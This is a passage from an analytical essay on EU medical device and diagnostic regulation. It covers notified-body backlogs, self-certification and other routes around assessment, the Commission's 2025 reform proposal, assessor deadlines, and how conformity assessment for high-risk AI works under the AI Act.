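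It is unclear whether this has harmed anyone, because good evidence would require comparing injuries or missed diagnoses from legacy products with those from newly certified ones. Published studies give a partial view for radiology AI. In 2020, Van Leeuwen and colleagues found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of the 100 products they examined. Among the 85 products that Antonissen and colleagues could follow from 2020 to 2023, the share without such evidence fell from 61% to 19%, so many older programs gained evidence while on sale. But only 43% had any studies of whether the program improved doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs. A product without published studies may still have good data in its confidential file.

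The extensions are also unfair to manufacturers that prepared on time. A company that paid for its new certificate in 2022 has had to compete with others that could put off the expense for years. The deadline for self-certified class D tests moved from 2022 to 2025 and then to 2027, so a manufacturer that waited for a postponement would have got one both times. Waiting would have been riskier if manufacturers had faced a deadline for submitting complete files instead of one for applying.

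## Routes that avoid the assessor

Manufacturers and hospitals have several ways to avoid a notified body, most of them legal. In the join-or-leave model, longer waits lead more manufacturers and hospitals to use them. This prediction is hard to check because hardly anyone counts how often companies take these routes, and because high costs and stricter evidence requirements also drive companies away.

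### Describing the product differently

The purpose a maker states for its product determines both the product's class and whether device law covers it at all, so a modest description can let a company avoid assessment entirely.

AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and draft the doctor's notes, are a recent example. The Swedish company Tandem Health had put its scribe in class I under the MDR, which let it certify the program itself. Sweden's Medical Products Agency then inspected the company and tried the scribe on simulated consultations. Tandem Health's *MDR Class I is not enough for an AI medical scribe* (2026) summarises the preliminary findings. The agency concluded that the scribe belongs in at least class IIa because the finished notes inform later decisions about care. Tandem's own risk file had listed delayed diagnosis as a possible result of misinterpreted information.

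The agency rated the mistake as minor, partly because Tandem was already preparing for class IIa certification. The company received that certificate in May 2026. Tandem acknowledges a commercial interest, because now that it has the certificate, a strict reading of the rules mostly burdens its competitors.

Great Britain has its own device law, and a similar program may need no certificate there. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from the British regulator MHRA, treats a scribe program as outside medical device law if it only summarises a consultation for the doctor to check. The same program becomes a medical device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer doesn't change this if the company makes medical claims elsewhere.

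How often companies misclassify their products is unknown. *Erfarenheter från Läkemedelsverkets tillsyn* (Sjöåker, 2026) reports that Sweden's Medical Products Agency wrote to 106 makers of class I products under the old directive, 65 of which made software. Common faults included wrong classification and having no agreement with a notified body, but Sjöåker gives no numbers for either.

Formal disputes are a poor guide to how often companies wrongly certify their own products. The European Commission counted 23 national decisions under the MDR in disputes between manufacturers and notified bodies over a product's class. Some decisions favored the manufacturer and others the notified body. Companies that wrongly self-certify never appear in this count because they have no notified body to dispute the class with.

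The twelve-person company with the tissue program has fewer ways to avoid assessment. Even the IVDR's default class, B, requires assessment by a notified body. To avoid that, the company would have to present its program as something other than a diagnostic, such as a research tool, and then it couldn't market the program to hospitals for use on patients.

### Tests that hospitals make themselves

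A hospital can do without a notified body by making its own test. Article 5(5) of the IVDR exempts a test from most of the regulation if a health institution in the EU makes and uses it, and doesn't produce it on an industrial scale. The hospital still has to show that the test is safe and performs well enough for its purpose, and that the hospital controls the risks, according to *Regulation of laboratory-developed tests and in-house in vitro diagnostic medical devices*. So a hospital could write its own version of the tissue program, but the company couldn't use the exemption to sell it one.

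The hospital must also explain why no equivalent commercial test would meet its patients' needs, although lawmakers have postponed this condition until the end of 2030. *Despite good intentions, the regulation on in vitro diagnostic medical devices (IVDR)* points out that nobody knows which justifications will be accepted. Many commercial tests come with their own equipment, while most hospital-made ones run on open platforms that a laboratory can adapt quickly in an outbreak. It is unclear whether a hospital may prefer its own test for that reason if a commercial one is just as accurate.

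There is no EU register of the tests that hospitals make in-house. The European Commission cites a study of one large Belgian university hospital, where about half of the diagnostics were made in-house and 70% of those had no alternative on the market. The study came out in 2021, a year before the IVDR applied, so the hospital can't have made these tests because of the IVDR backlog. The new rules may discourage this route. Participants in one of the Commission's consultations estimated that hospitals would give up 75% of such tests because of the regulatory burden, but those participants wanted lighter rules.

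### National exemptions

Article 59 of the MDR lets a national authority allow a device on its territory without a conformity assessment if this serves public health or patients' health. Article 54 of the IVDR does the same for diagnostics. The European Commission counted 750 such exemptions under the MDR since 2020 and 49 under the IVDR since 2022. The Commission can also extend an exemption to the whole EU, but has done so only once.

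These figures overstate the number of products, because several countries often exempted the same device. The MDR count also goes back to the first year of the pandemic, so it probably includes emergency supplies unrelated to the backlog.

Article 97 of the MDR lets an authority give a device's maker a reasonable period to comply if it finds that the device breaks the rules but poses no unacceptable risk. In late 2022, the member states agreed to use this for devices whose old certificates ran out before the new ones were ready. The 2023 extension then made it unnecessary for most of these devices. There seems to be no EU-wide count of the devices that stayed on sale this way.

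With both articles, a public authority decides whether the product may be sold, so a company can't choose these routes on its own.

### Launching in another market

A company with a new product can also seek approval elsewhere first. The most cited evidence comes from MedTech Europe's *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024), which asked companies where they preferred to get a new product's first approval, before and after the new regulations applied:

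| Companies | Respondents | Preferred the EU before | Prefer the EU after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large device makers | 64 | 72% | 39% | −33 |
| Small and medium device makers | 74 | 77% | 58% | −19 |
| Large diagnostics makers | 33 | 85% | 45% | −40 |
| Small and medium diagnostics makers | 40 | 92% | 80% | −12 |

The last column appears in the survey's summary as drops of 33%, 19%, 40% and 12%. These are percentage-point changes in the share of companies that name the EU as their first choice, not falls in the number of products launched in Europe. The 40-point drop amounts to about 13 companies.

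The companies also reported their earlier preference years later, in 2024, to an association that was campaigning to change the rules. Still, the shift among large companies is too big to dismiss.

Most of the large device makers that turned away from the EU now prefer the United States, whose share rose from 14% to 44%. They avoid the notified body at first, but the FDA reviews many of the same products, so they have mostly just changed assessors. They may still bring the product to Europe later. Smaller companies moved less, perhaps because they find it harder to sell overseas. The twelve-person company already has an interested hospital in Europe and may have no customers elsewhere.

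Part of the shift may simply reverse Europe's earlier advantage. The European Commission notes that under the directives, European patients could get some complex devices several years before Americans did, but that the evidence was sometimes too weak and some devices were later withdrawn. Lawmakers wanted stronger evidence, which takes time to collect.

Some products may never reach any market. About half of device makers told MedTech Europe that the MDR had reduced their projects to develop new devices, while 19% of large companies and 13% of smaller ones reported an increase. But around 40% had raised their research budgets.

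### Withdrawing the product

Nobody knows how many products manufacturers have withdrawn because of the new regulations. There was no reliable count of devices on the EU market beforehand, and the European Commission concluded that it couldn't credibly estimate the effect. Manufacturers and health professionals gave the Commission estimates that 20% to 53% of medical devices and 17% to 22% of diagnostics would disappear.

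Official warnings suggest much less disruption so far. The Commission's December 2025 evaluation counted about 40 notices of supply problems since reporting became mandatory that January, around a third of them for products with no alternative. These numbers can both be roughly right, since companies don't have to report discontinuing a product that hospitals can easily replace, and many older products can stay on sale until 2027 or later.

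Some withdrawals are ordinary, since companies drop old products under any law. But in one industry survey that the Commission cites, 58% of manufacturers discontinuing products in the EU planned to keep selling them elsewhere, so those products can't all have been obsolete.

Orphan devices are the most worrying case, because patients with rare conditions often have no alternative. In MedTech Europe's survey, 52% of orphan device makers planned to move all their orphan devices to the MDR, and 29% planned to move none. Among diagnostics makers, 27% expected to move less than 5% of their orphan products.

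### Waiting, cost or evidence

Waiting seems unlikely to be the main reason for withdrawals, so more assessors might not prevent many of them. Manufacturers told the European Commission that they dropped products because the revenue didn't justify approval, sales were low or the product was near the end of its life. A long queue also does little harm to makers of legacy devices.

According to MedTech Europe, device makers paid notified bodies an average of €176,202 to assess technical documentation, while their own staff costs for getting the certificate averaged about €3.4 million. The figures vary a lot between companies, and slow assessments can add to staff costs. But a company would have to pay for most of this work even if an assessor started reviewing its file immediately.

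Evidence requirements can also cause delays that look like a queue for assessors. Half of device makers and 30% of diagnostics makers said that at least one certificate had been refused or badly delayed because the notified body challenged their clinical or performance evidence. Their most common complaint was that they didn't know what evidence the body expected. Hiring more assessors wouldn't have helped these companies much if the assessors still disagreed about what evidence to expect.

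Of 96 device makers asked in the survey what would help them most, 28 mentioned clearer and more consistent requirements, 27 mentioned predictable timelines, and 18 mentioned more capacity at notified bodies. However, 93% of the device makers in the survey had already moved at least some products to the MDR, so companies that couldn't find an assessor had little influence on the result.

Waiting probably matters more for new products. MedTech Europe lists the length of assessment as a likely reason for launching elsewhere, along with its cost, unpredictability and unclear evidence requirements. But the survey doesn't separate these causes. If companies came back when waits got shorter and the evidence requirements stayed the same, that would be a much better sign that they had gone elsewhere because of the wait.

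### Do backlogs push products onto riskier routes?

It is plausible that companies certify products themselves to avoid a long queue and that some of these products are dangerous. But there are no figures on misclassification or hospital-made tests over time to compare with waiting times. Tandem attributes its case to uncertainty about the rules and doesn't mention a queue.

It is also unclear how dangerous unassessed products are. *JAMS 2.0* (2026), published by the Slovenian regulator JAZMP, reports on 30 joint inspections of manufacturers in 14 European countries in 2024 and 2025. Inspectors found at least one breach of the rules every time, but no critical ones. Sjöåker reports 45 major and 172 minor breaches in total. The published results don't separate manufacturers that had a notified body from those that certified their own products, so they can't show which group did worse.

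A lack of known problems may also just reflect a lack of inspections. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Supervision of medical devices is ineffective* (2025) found that many companies were unlikely to be inspected, that some hadn't registered, and that hospitals underreported incidents. The inspectorate responsible for hospital-made devices didn't have full data on which devices hospitals were making.

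Safety alerts are no more conclusive. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* describes a study of 447 alerts that the British regulator issued between 2006 and 2010, of which 132 concerned low-risk devices and 60 concerned high-risk devices. Comparing the risks would require knowing how many of each were on sale. If there were ten times as many low-risk products, each was about a fifth as likely to lead to an alert as a high-risk product, but if there were only twice as many, the two were about equally likely to do so. Even the right rates wouldn't isolate the effect of assessment, because the law requires notified bodies to assess the more dangerous products.

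Studies of hospital-made tests come closest to a direct comparison, and their results vary widely by test. The worst results are for HER2, a protein doctors test for when choosing drugs for breast cancer. *Immunohistochemical expression of HER2 in breast cancer* analysed results from a quality scheme that sends laboratories the same samples. Laboratory-made tests had a false-negative rate of 25%, compared with 11% for approved tests, and a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with zero. A patient with a false negative may miss a drug that would have helped.

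Laboratory-made tests and an approved test differed little in how often they detected mutations in EGFR, a gene tested to guide lung cancer treatment. *The Clinical and Economic Impact of Inaccurate EGFR Mutation Tests* reports that the laboratory-made tests detected 96.8% of mutations and the approved test detected 98.1%. The laboratory-made tests gave no valid result for 15.6% of samples, compared with 8.9% for the approved test.

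*Performance of the cobas EBV and cobas BKV assays* compared measurements of the Epstein-Barr virus at five European sites. The commercial test was off by at most about 23% on average at any site, while one site's own test gave readings about eight times too high. *External quality assessment of genetic testing for Glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase deficiency* covered a Chinese quality scheme for testing for a genetic blood disorder. It found acceptable or better results at all 14 laboratories with commercial kits and at eight of the nine with their own tests, but a difference of one laboratory is too small to support a conclusion.

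Laboratory-made tests seem to be less consistent, and sometimes much less accurate. But these studies mainly compare factory-made tests with laboratory-made ones. A commercial test may do better because a factory makes it the same way every time, whether or not an outsider has checked it. Under the old directive in Europe, outsiders usually had not checked commercial tests.

No one seems to have published a European comparison of injuries from self-certified and certified medical devices of similar risk. The claim that backlogs push products onto riskier routes may therefore be true, but it is unproven.

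### When an assessment would add little

Knowing whether a product was assessed isn't enough to tell whether it is safe. The PIP implants, for example, had a certificate. In the United States, *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* found that companies had recalled 197 of 3,194 devices that the FDA had cleared, 11 of them for the most serious category of risk.

Some assessments are also fairly light. *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* reports that the notified body reviews the technical file, including basic clinical data, for only a sample of class IIa software products. Only class III software gets a more extensive clinical review. The paper still argues that a lack of outside evaluation probably explains the problems researchers found with self-certified skin cancer apps, but this is a judgement that doesn't rest on a comparison with assessed apps.

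Suppose that two in every 100 products of some type have a serious fault and that a notified body would find one of the two. MDR fees in MedTech Europe's survey averaged about €313,000 for the company's procedures and the technical file together, so assessing all 100 products would cost about €31 million in fees to find one fault. That could be poor value for a scribe whose notes a doctor reads before signing, but good value for the tissue program, where one fault might leave cancer undetected in hundreds of patients. The calculation leaves out faults that companies fix because they know an assessor is coming, which may be the larger benefit.

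If a hospital-made test has no commercial alternative, the hospital may have to choose between using it unassessed and having no test. In that case, even a test that misses a quarter of cases can be better than none, provided doctors know how often it is wrong.

EUDAMED, the EU's device database, may provide better data now that registration is mandatory, as of May 2026. Once its incident-reporting module is also running, researchers could compare self-certified software with certified software of the same kind. For hospital-made tests, quality schemes like the one that tested HER2 will probably remain the best source of data.

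## Ways to shorten the queue and their effect on quality

Regulators can shorten a queue by adding assessors, sending them fewer products, asking for less work on each product, setting deadlines or changing who goes first. The EU is trying all of these. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite much of the MDR and IVDR, and in May 2026 it separately adopted binding time limits for notified bodies. Some of these measures remove duplicated work, while others speed up assessment by having assessors check less.

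### The proposal and its progress

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is meant to make certification cheaper and more predictable, and the Commission expects it to save more than €3 billion a year. It published an estimate of the savings but no impact assessment, which would have compared the proposal with other options, explaining that the measures were targeted simplifications without viable alternatives.

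That decision was contentious. The Commission cites a 2024 European Parliament resolution calling for reform. But *S&Ds*, from the centre-left S&D Group, reports that the resolution supported a revision only after a thorough impact assessment, and that the group had successfully opposed calls to abolish recertification without one. DSV (2026), which represents Germany's social insurers, found that more than three quarters of the MDR's articles would change, with potentially far-reaching effects on patient safety.

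The Commission reports broad support in its consultation, but companies and business associations sent 61% of the 427 submissions. Notified bodies sent five and consumer organisations one. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, also welcomed the proposal by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions.

Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text, with some changes. Five days later the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its own negotiating position. The two institutions still have to agree on a final text.

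The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies, criticised the committee for reducing independent checks and exempting medical products from parts of the AI Act. In *Medizinprodukte*, the association welcomed some progress in the Council's position but again warned of safety gaps. Several TÜV companies are notified bodies, so they would lose work if the EU required fewer checks.

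### More assessors

The Commission wants to streamline the designation of new notified bodies, which has taken about three years on average. It would also drop the full reassessment that each body now undergoes every five years. In exchange, a joint team of national and EU experts would help monitor each body at least every two years.

Notified bodies fear that a joint inspection every two years would leave them less time for manufacturers. Team-NB's *MD/IVD targeted revision of EU rules* (2026), which about 50 experts from notified bodies helped to write, reports that follow-up work after a joint inspection often lasts more than a year, so they would hardly ever be finished. The notified bodies suggest holding joint inspections only when there is a specific reason, or letting them replace the annual national ones. The second option seems better, because weak supervision of notified bodies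 was one of the reasons for the MDR.

The proposal would also require notified bodies to charge small manufacturers less, and let the Commission set the level and structure of fees. Team-NB says the discount could reach 50%, and that small and micro companies make up over 77% of its members' clients. It predicts that some notified bodies would close.

A discount could hurt small companies even if no notified body closes. If a small company pays half as much as a large one for the same work, a short-staffed body has a financial reason to turn the small one away. The twelve-person company with the tissue program would benefit from the discount only if a notified body still accepted it as a client.

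Since 1992, the United States has instead used FDA fees to pay for more reviewers. Reviews got faster, and the benefits were probably large. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit on the harm was about 56,000 years of life lost, from drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons.

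Other studies are less reassuring. Frank and colleagues (*Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals*, 2014) compared drugs approved before and after the change. Within 16 years of approval, about 27% of the newer drugs had received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 21% of the older ones. Reviewers could have missed more problems, but the FDA may also have become more willing to issue warnings. Olson's *The Risk We Bear* (2008) linked faster reviews to more reports of serious side effects.

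The American fees go to a single public agency, so a company can't take its drug to a more lenient one. European manufacturers choose their notified body, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows the risk of letting companies choose. Industrial plants there had to pick and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the usual system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a sample of their measurements repeated. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

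Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for particulates (fine dust and soot) were over the legal limit, but independent measurements showed that 59% were. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Hiring more auditors under the old system would probably just have produced more false reports.

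European notified bodies are under more pressure to be honest than Gujarat's auditors were. National authorities review a sample of their files, and losing a designation would harm a body far more than losing a client. Device makers also report many refusals and delays over evidence, so assessors don't seem to approve whatever their clients send them.

Still, notified bodies worry about competing on leniency. Team-NB warns of a "race to the bottom" if the law lets manufacturers claim lighter treatment on vague grounds, because a body that rejects such a claim may lose the client to one that accepts it. Fixed fees wouldn't prevent this, because notified bodies that can't compete on price have more reason to compete on speed or leniency. Gujarat addressed the problem by taking away the plants' choice of auditor, but the Commission hasn't proposed that for manufacturers.

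### Fewer products and lighter checks

Sending assessors less work can shorten a queue as much as hiring more of them. If lawmakers exempt one in ten files at the notified body that receives 9.5 files a month and can finish ten, the average time per file falls from two months to about three weeks. Increasing capacity by a tenth would have almost the same effect without exempting any products from assessment.

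The Commission would remove some work entirely. Reusable surgical instruments, accessories to active implants and some software would move to lower risk classes. Most of the reduction, though, would come from lighter checks on products that still need a certificate:

| | Current rule | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Length of certificate | At most five years, then renewal | Normally no expiry, with periodic reviews |
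| Files for most medium-risk products | One per group or category at first, others while the certificate is valid | One per group or category, others only if safety data raise concerns |
| Files for class B diagnostics | One per category at first, others later | One for the maker's whole range |
| Sterile class A diagnostics | Notified body checks sterility | No notified body |
| Routine audits | At least once a year | Every two years if there are no safety issues |
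| Unannounced audits | Required from time to time | Only for a specific reason |

The twelve-person company would gain little at first. Its program would stay in class C, and since it is the company's only product, the assessors would still examine its file. The company would save money later, when it no longer had to renew the certificate and was perhaps audited only every other year.

Renewals are a large part of the future workload. If each of the roughly 18,000 MDR certificates issued by February 2026 needed renewal every five years, there would be about 3,600 renewals a year, or about 60% of the number of certificates added in the preceding twelve months. The true number would be lower, because some of the 18,000 replaced earlier ones. Renewals would also bunch up, because the certificates that manufacturers rush to get before the 2028 deadline would all expire around 2033.

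Renewals can be made much lighter, so it isn't clear that they had to be removed. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026), which is already in force, notified bodies are not to repeat the original assessment when they renew a certificate. They should concentrate on changes to the product, safety data since its launch and whether it still matches the state of the art. Someone still has to look at the product again on a fixed date. The periodic reviews in the proposal could serve the same purpose, but only if they are thorough enough.

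The reduction in file checks is more worrying. Team-NB reports that notified bodies now examine 5% to 15% of the devices in each medium-risk group while the certificate is valid, and that a group often contains more than 100 devices. For a group of 100, that means 5 to 15 files. Under the proposal, assessors would examine one file at the start and others only if safety data gave them a reason. A manufacturer could then prepare one file well and neglect the rest.

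This matters most for diagnostics, because no third party had checked most of them before the IVDR. Team-NB says many of these products have very poor documentation, and that manufacturers won't submit a significant number of them because they can't meet the requirements. If so, part of the fall in the number of products on the market is an intended effect of the IVDR.

The Commission also wants a broader category of "well-established technologies", which would get lighter treatment. The MDR now lists specific products, such as screws and plates. The Commission would replace the lists with a general definition based on existing guidance, because it considers these devices less risky than others in the same class. Notified bodies have already seen manufacturers interpret that guidance too loosely. Team-NB describes a smartphone app for ultrasound images whose maker claimed it was well established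 after 18 months on the American market.

According to Team-NB, even high-risk devices that met the definition could go on sale without a notified body examining their technical documentation, which would be less oversight than under the old directives. Team-NB accepts lighter rules for simple implants such as screws, but it wants a narrow definition or a binding list, and it opposes reducing oversight of class III devices solely because they meet the definition. This seems reasonable, since a list is slower to update but much harder to stretch to cover other devices.

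In response to the safety objections, the Commission argues that excessive requirements can harm patients too, by leading companies to withdraw useful products or delay new ones. It also argues that closer supervision of notified bodies will keep standards high, but this supervision can't reveal a fault in a file that no assessor has opened. The most useful figure would be how often later file checks and unannounced audits have found serious faults that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. If they almost never have, the Commission is right to drop these checks and audits.

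Team-NB and the TÜV-Verband would rather make manufacturers earn lighter checks. In Team-NB's version, a company would qualify after two successful periodic reviews, or about six years, without major problems. Checks would become stricter again as products age, because their materials or cybersecurity may be out of date. This would direct assessors' time to where they expect faults. It would also favour established companies further, because a newcomer with an equally good product would face about six years of full checks. However, newcomers would benefit if assessors spent the time they saved on new applications.

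Reducing assessors' work can also reduce the number of assessors. Under the guidance for notified bodies, assessors must carry out a minimum number of assessments in their field to stay qualified. Team-NB warns that bodies may give up specialised fields in which they no longer get enough practice. Its members earn money from assessments and so have a reason to oppose the cuts, but the warning is plausible. If one of only three bodies covering an unusual technology gives it up, makers of products that use it could wait longer even though assessors have less work overall.

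### Deadlines for assessors

The Commission didn't need Parliament's approval to set time limits, because existing law already let it specify how notified bodies work. It published a draft in December 2025, and the notified bodies responded within days in Team-NB's *Annex VII* (2025). The final limits are close to the draft:

| Step | Draft | Team-NB's request | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the application and signing the contract | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
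| Auditing the quality system | 120 days | 120 days | 120 days |
| Examining a product's file | 90 days | 150 days | 90 days |
| Deciding and issuing the certificate | 15 days | 25 days | 20 days |

The clock stops while the notified body waits for the manufacturer to answer questions or correct faults. The final version allows four such interruptions for the audit and four for the file, up from three in the draft. The clock also stops while the body waits for a medicines authority, an expert panel or a reference laboratory. A notified body that misses the deadline has to continue the assessment and can't refuse a certificate for that reason alone.

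Manufacturers mostly like the limits. RAPS's *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies* quotes MedTech Europe as saying the draft would make assessments more predictable. MedTech Europe (2026) still listed slow and unpredictable assessment among the reasons for wider reform, along with costs and inconsistent interpretation. BVMed, the German manufacturers' association, also welcomed the requirement to state timelines in price quotations, which it thinks may encourage notified bodies to compete.

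The new limits would shorten a typical assessment from sixteen months to about thirteen and a half, if manufacturers still take nine months to do their part. Notified bodies now take the other seven months. The limits would allow them 140 days, or about four and a half months, from contract to certificate, because the audit and the file review normally run in parallel.

The wait may also move to a stage that no deadline covers. The audit and file review must start the day after the contract is signed "unless otherwise agreed", so a busy notified body could offer contracts only to companies that agree to a delay like BSI's five months for software, or turn new applicants away. It would then meet every deadline while companies waited just as long as before.

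Notified bodies will have to publish reports on their timelines and costs, a requirement Team-NB opposed. These reports will be much more useful if they include the time between contract and first review and the number of applicants turned away.

Team-NB's main concern is training. New assessors learn by working on real files under supervision, which takes longer than having an experienced colleague do the work alone. With only 90 days per file, small and new bodies may have no time to train them. A deadline can therefore speed up current reviews but leave fewer qualified assessors for files that arrive in 2028.

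Deadlines can also make assessments worse. The best-known evidence is *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn. The 1992 law that introduced the FDA's fees also set target dates for the agency's decisions, at first 12 months for ordinary drugs and six for urgent ones. Approvals then began to cluster in the last weeks before the target date.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before the deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a later serious warning. For example, if companies had withdrawn 2% of the other drugs, they would have withdrawn about 10% of those approved just before the deadline.

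These estimates are very imprecise, because companies withdraw few drugs. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the effect could have been anywhere from small to very large. FDA staff also disputed the data in a letter to the journal. Carpenter and his co-authors published a corrected analysis and stood by their main conclusion. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

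Drugs that raise difficult questions take longer to review, so they are more likely to reach the deadline, and they might have caused more harm even after an unhurried review. But the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably difficult too. Hurried reviews therefore seem the more likely cause of the additional harm, though the study can't prove this because it didn't assign deadlines at random.

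How far this applies to notified bodies depends on how they use the interruptions. An assessor who is short of time can stop the clock by asking the manufacturer another question, which gives some protection against a hasty approval. But only four interruptions are allowed, and the published reports will make lateness embarrassing. A deadline mostly removes idle time between steps if the notified body has enough staff, but otherwise it shortens the wait by making assessments less thorough.

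### A different order of service

The Commission's proposal would for the first time legally require notified bodies to give priority to some products, namely those that an expert panel decides are breakthrough or orphan devices. Notified bodies would also have to review parts of the file for these devices as the manufacturer finishes them, which can save months compared with waiting for a complete file.

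For breakthrough products, notified bodies could also issue certificates on condition that the manufacturer collects more clinical data after launch. Patients would get the product sooner but with less evidence behind it, which is sensible if they have no good alternative and the manufacturer actually collects the data. Some orphan devices already sold under the old directives could stay on sale beyond the transition deadlines. This would help the patients who rely on them, but the devices would still rely on the old evidence.

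Giving a few products priority delays the others only slightly if the priority products take up just 2% of assessors' time. If the panel classifies a third of new products as breakthroughs, ordinary applicants will wait noticeably longer. Applicants can also end up waiting for the panel's decision, which is one reason Team-NB wants a permanent panel for these decisions.

The US government has already used priority review to decide which AI products its staff could use first. In 2024 FedRAMP, the programme that checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them, set up a priority lane for generative AI. The lane was limited to three services of each type, such as chatbots and coding tools, which protected other applicants because only a few services could overtake them.

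In August 2025 FedRAMP said it would prioritise conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. To qualify, a vendor had to offer features that large organisations need, such as single sign-on, and keep the government's data separate from the data it used to train models. It also had to show demand from large agencies. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity were among the first to benefit.

These criteria favour well-known companies. A small vendor with a better chatbot would have trouble showing that several large agencies want it, because agency staff can't easily try it before it is authorised. A specialised program, such as one that checks satellite images for flood damage, wouldn't qualify because it isn't conversational.

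It is hard to say how much time the new order itself saved, because the chosen services also used FedRAMP 20x, a newer and faster procedure that relies more on automated checks and doesn't require an agency to sponsor the vendor. Going first probably saved the chosen services little time and delayed other applicants little, because FedRAMP had already cut its final review from more than a year to about five weeks in 2025.

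Some agencies could also use the same companies' models without waiting for this decision, through cloud providers that were already authorised. Microsoft, for example, offered OpenAI's models on its government cloud. The priority rule therefore mattered most for vendors that wanted to sell their own chatbots directly. FedRAMP checks whether such a service protects government data, but doesn't test whether the chatbot's answers are correct.

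## High-risk AI under the EU AI Act

The AI Act also relies on notified bodies, but most makers of high-risk AI will never need one because they may assess their own systems. A shortage of assessors would therefore have little effect on hiring software, but it could keep face recognition systems off the market. The rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet, so the medical device backlog is the best available guide to what a shortage would do.

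### Which systems need a notified body

Article 43 of the Act determines who assesses a high-risk system. A provider, the Act's term for a company that develops an AI system or has one developed to sell under its own name, can find its procedure by answering four questions:

1. *Does an EU product safety law cover the system, either as a product or as a safety component of one?* These laws cover medical devices, lifts, toys and several other products. If the law requires an outside assessment of the product, the AI is high-risk. The provider then follows the product's own procedure, and the AI requirements become part of it.
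2. *If not, does the Act list the system's use as high-risk?* The list has eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. A system outside them needs no conformity assessment under the Act.
3. *Is the listed use biometric?* In the other seven areas, the provider assesses the system itself.
4. *If it is biometric, does the provider fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications?* If so, it may choose between self-assessment and a notified body. Otherwise it needs a notified body.

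Harmonised standards are technical standards that the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. The law presumes that a provider who follows them meets the requirements they cover. The Commission can adopt common specifications itself as a substitute.

According to European Parliament Research, the standards organisations missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Unless the others are ready in time or the Commission adopts common specifications, every new biometric system will need assessment by a notified body when the rules start to apply. Assessors would then have the most work while lacking an agreed standard to check the systems against.

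Missing standards can have the same effect on regulated products. Some product laws, such as the one on toys, let manufacturers that follow harmonised standards do without a notified body. For products containing high-risk AI, manufacturers keep this option only if they also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

Biometric systems have two special cases. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority acts in place of the notified body. If a company builds the system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is usually responsible for the assessment, but the Office has to entrust the work to a notified body, which the provider pays. The Commission, rather than the provider, would apparently choose the assessor, which would remove part of the usual conflict of interest. But it would have to choose from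 the same small group of notified bodies as everyone else.

### Three examples

| | Program that ranks job applicants | Face recognition at a stadium | Tissue program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | Employment is a listed area | Biometrics is a listed area | The IVDR requires a notified body |
| Who assesses it | The provider | A notified body, unless the provider fully applies official standards | The notified body that assesses it under the IVDR |
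| When the rules apply | December 2027 | December 2027 | August 2028 |

The maker of a hiring program certifies it without a notified body, so the maker doesn't have to wait for one. The missing standards only leave the maker with less official guidance on what to check. An unfair program could reject thousands of qualified applicants before anyone outside the company examined it, although authorities can inspect it once it is on sale. Requiring a notified body might prevent some of this harm, but every maker of hiring software would then need an assessor, and most of those assessors don't exist yet.

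The stadium program compares the faces of people at the entrance with photographs of banned fans. If the standards are ready and the company follows them, it can assess the program itself and start selling. If the standards are not ready, it has to find a notified body that covers remote biometric identification. If the company could sell €50,000 of software a month and the whole process takes a year, it loses €600,000 in sales because a standards committee was late, even if the program is no less safe.

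The AI Act adds requirements for the tissue program on matters such as biased data, robustness and human oversight. Team-NB stresses that a single procedure covers both laws, but the notified body must be authorized to assess AI as well as diagnostics.

Medical software is high-risk under the product route only if it needs a notified body. Jacobs and colleagues criticise this link because adding AI can make a product more dangerous without changing its class under the older law. They point to custom-made medical devices, most of which need no notified body even in the higher risk classes. A custom-made program could therefore inform decisions that might cause a patient's death without counting as high-risk AI.

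They also found that many product procedures include no mandatory audit of the maker's quality management system, which is central to the AI Act's own procedures. In July 2026, lawmakers amended Article 43 to require an assessment of that system for AI in regulated products too. This closes the gap but gives notified bodies in those sectors more work for each product.

### Why lawmakers postponed the rules

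The amendment to Article 43 was part of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It also moved the dates on which the high-risk rules start to apply:

| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
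| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

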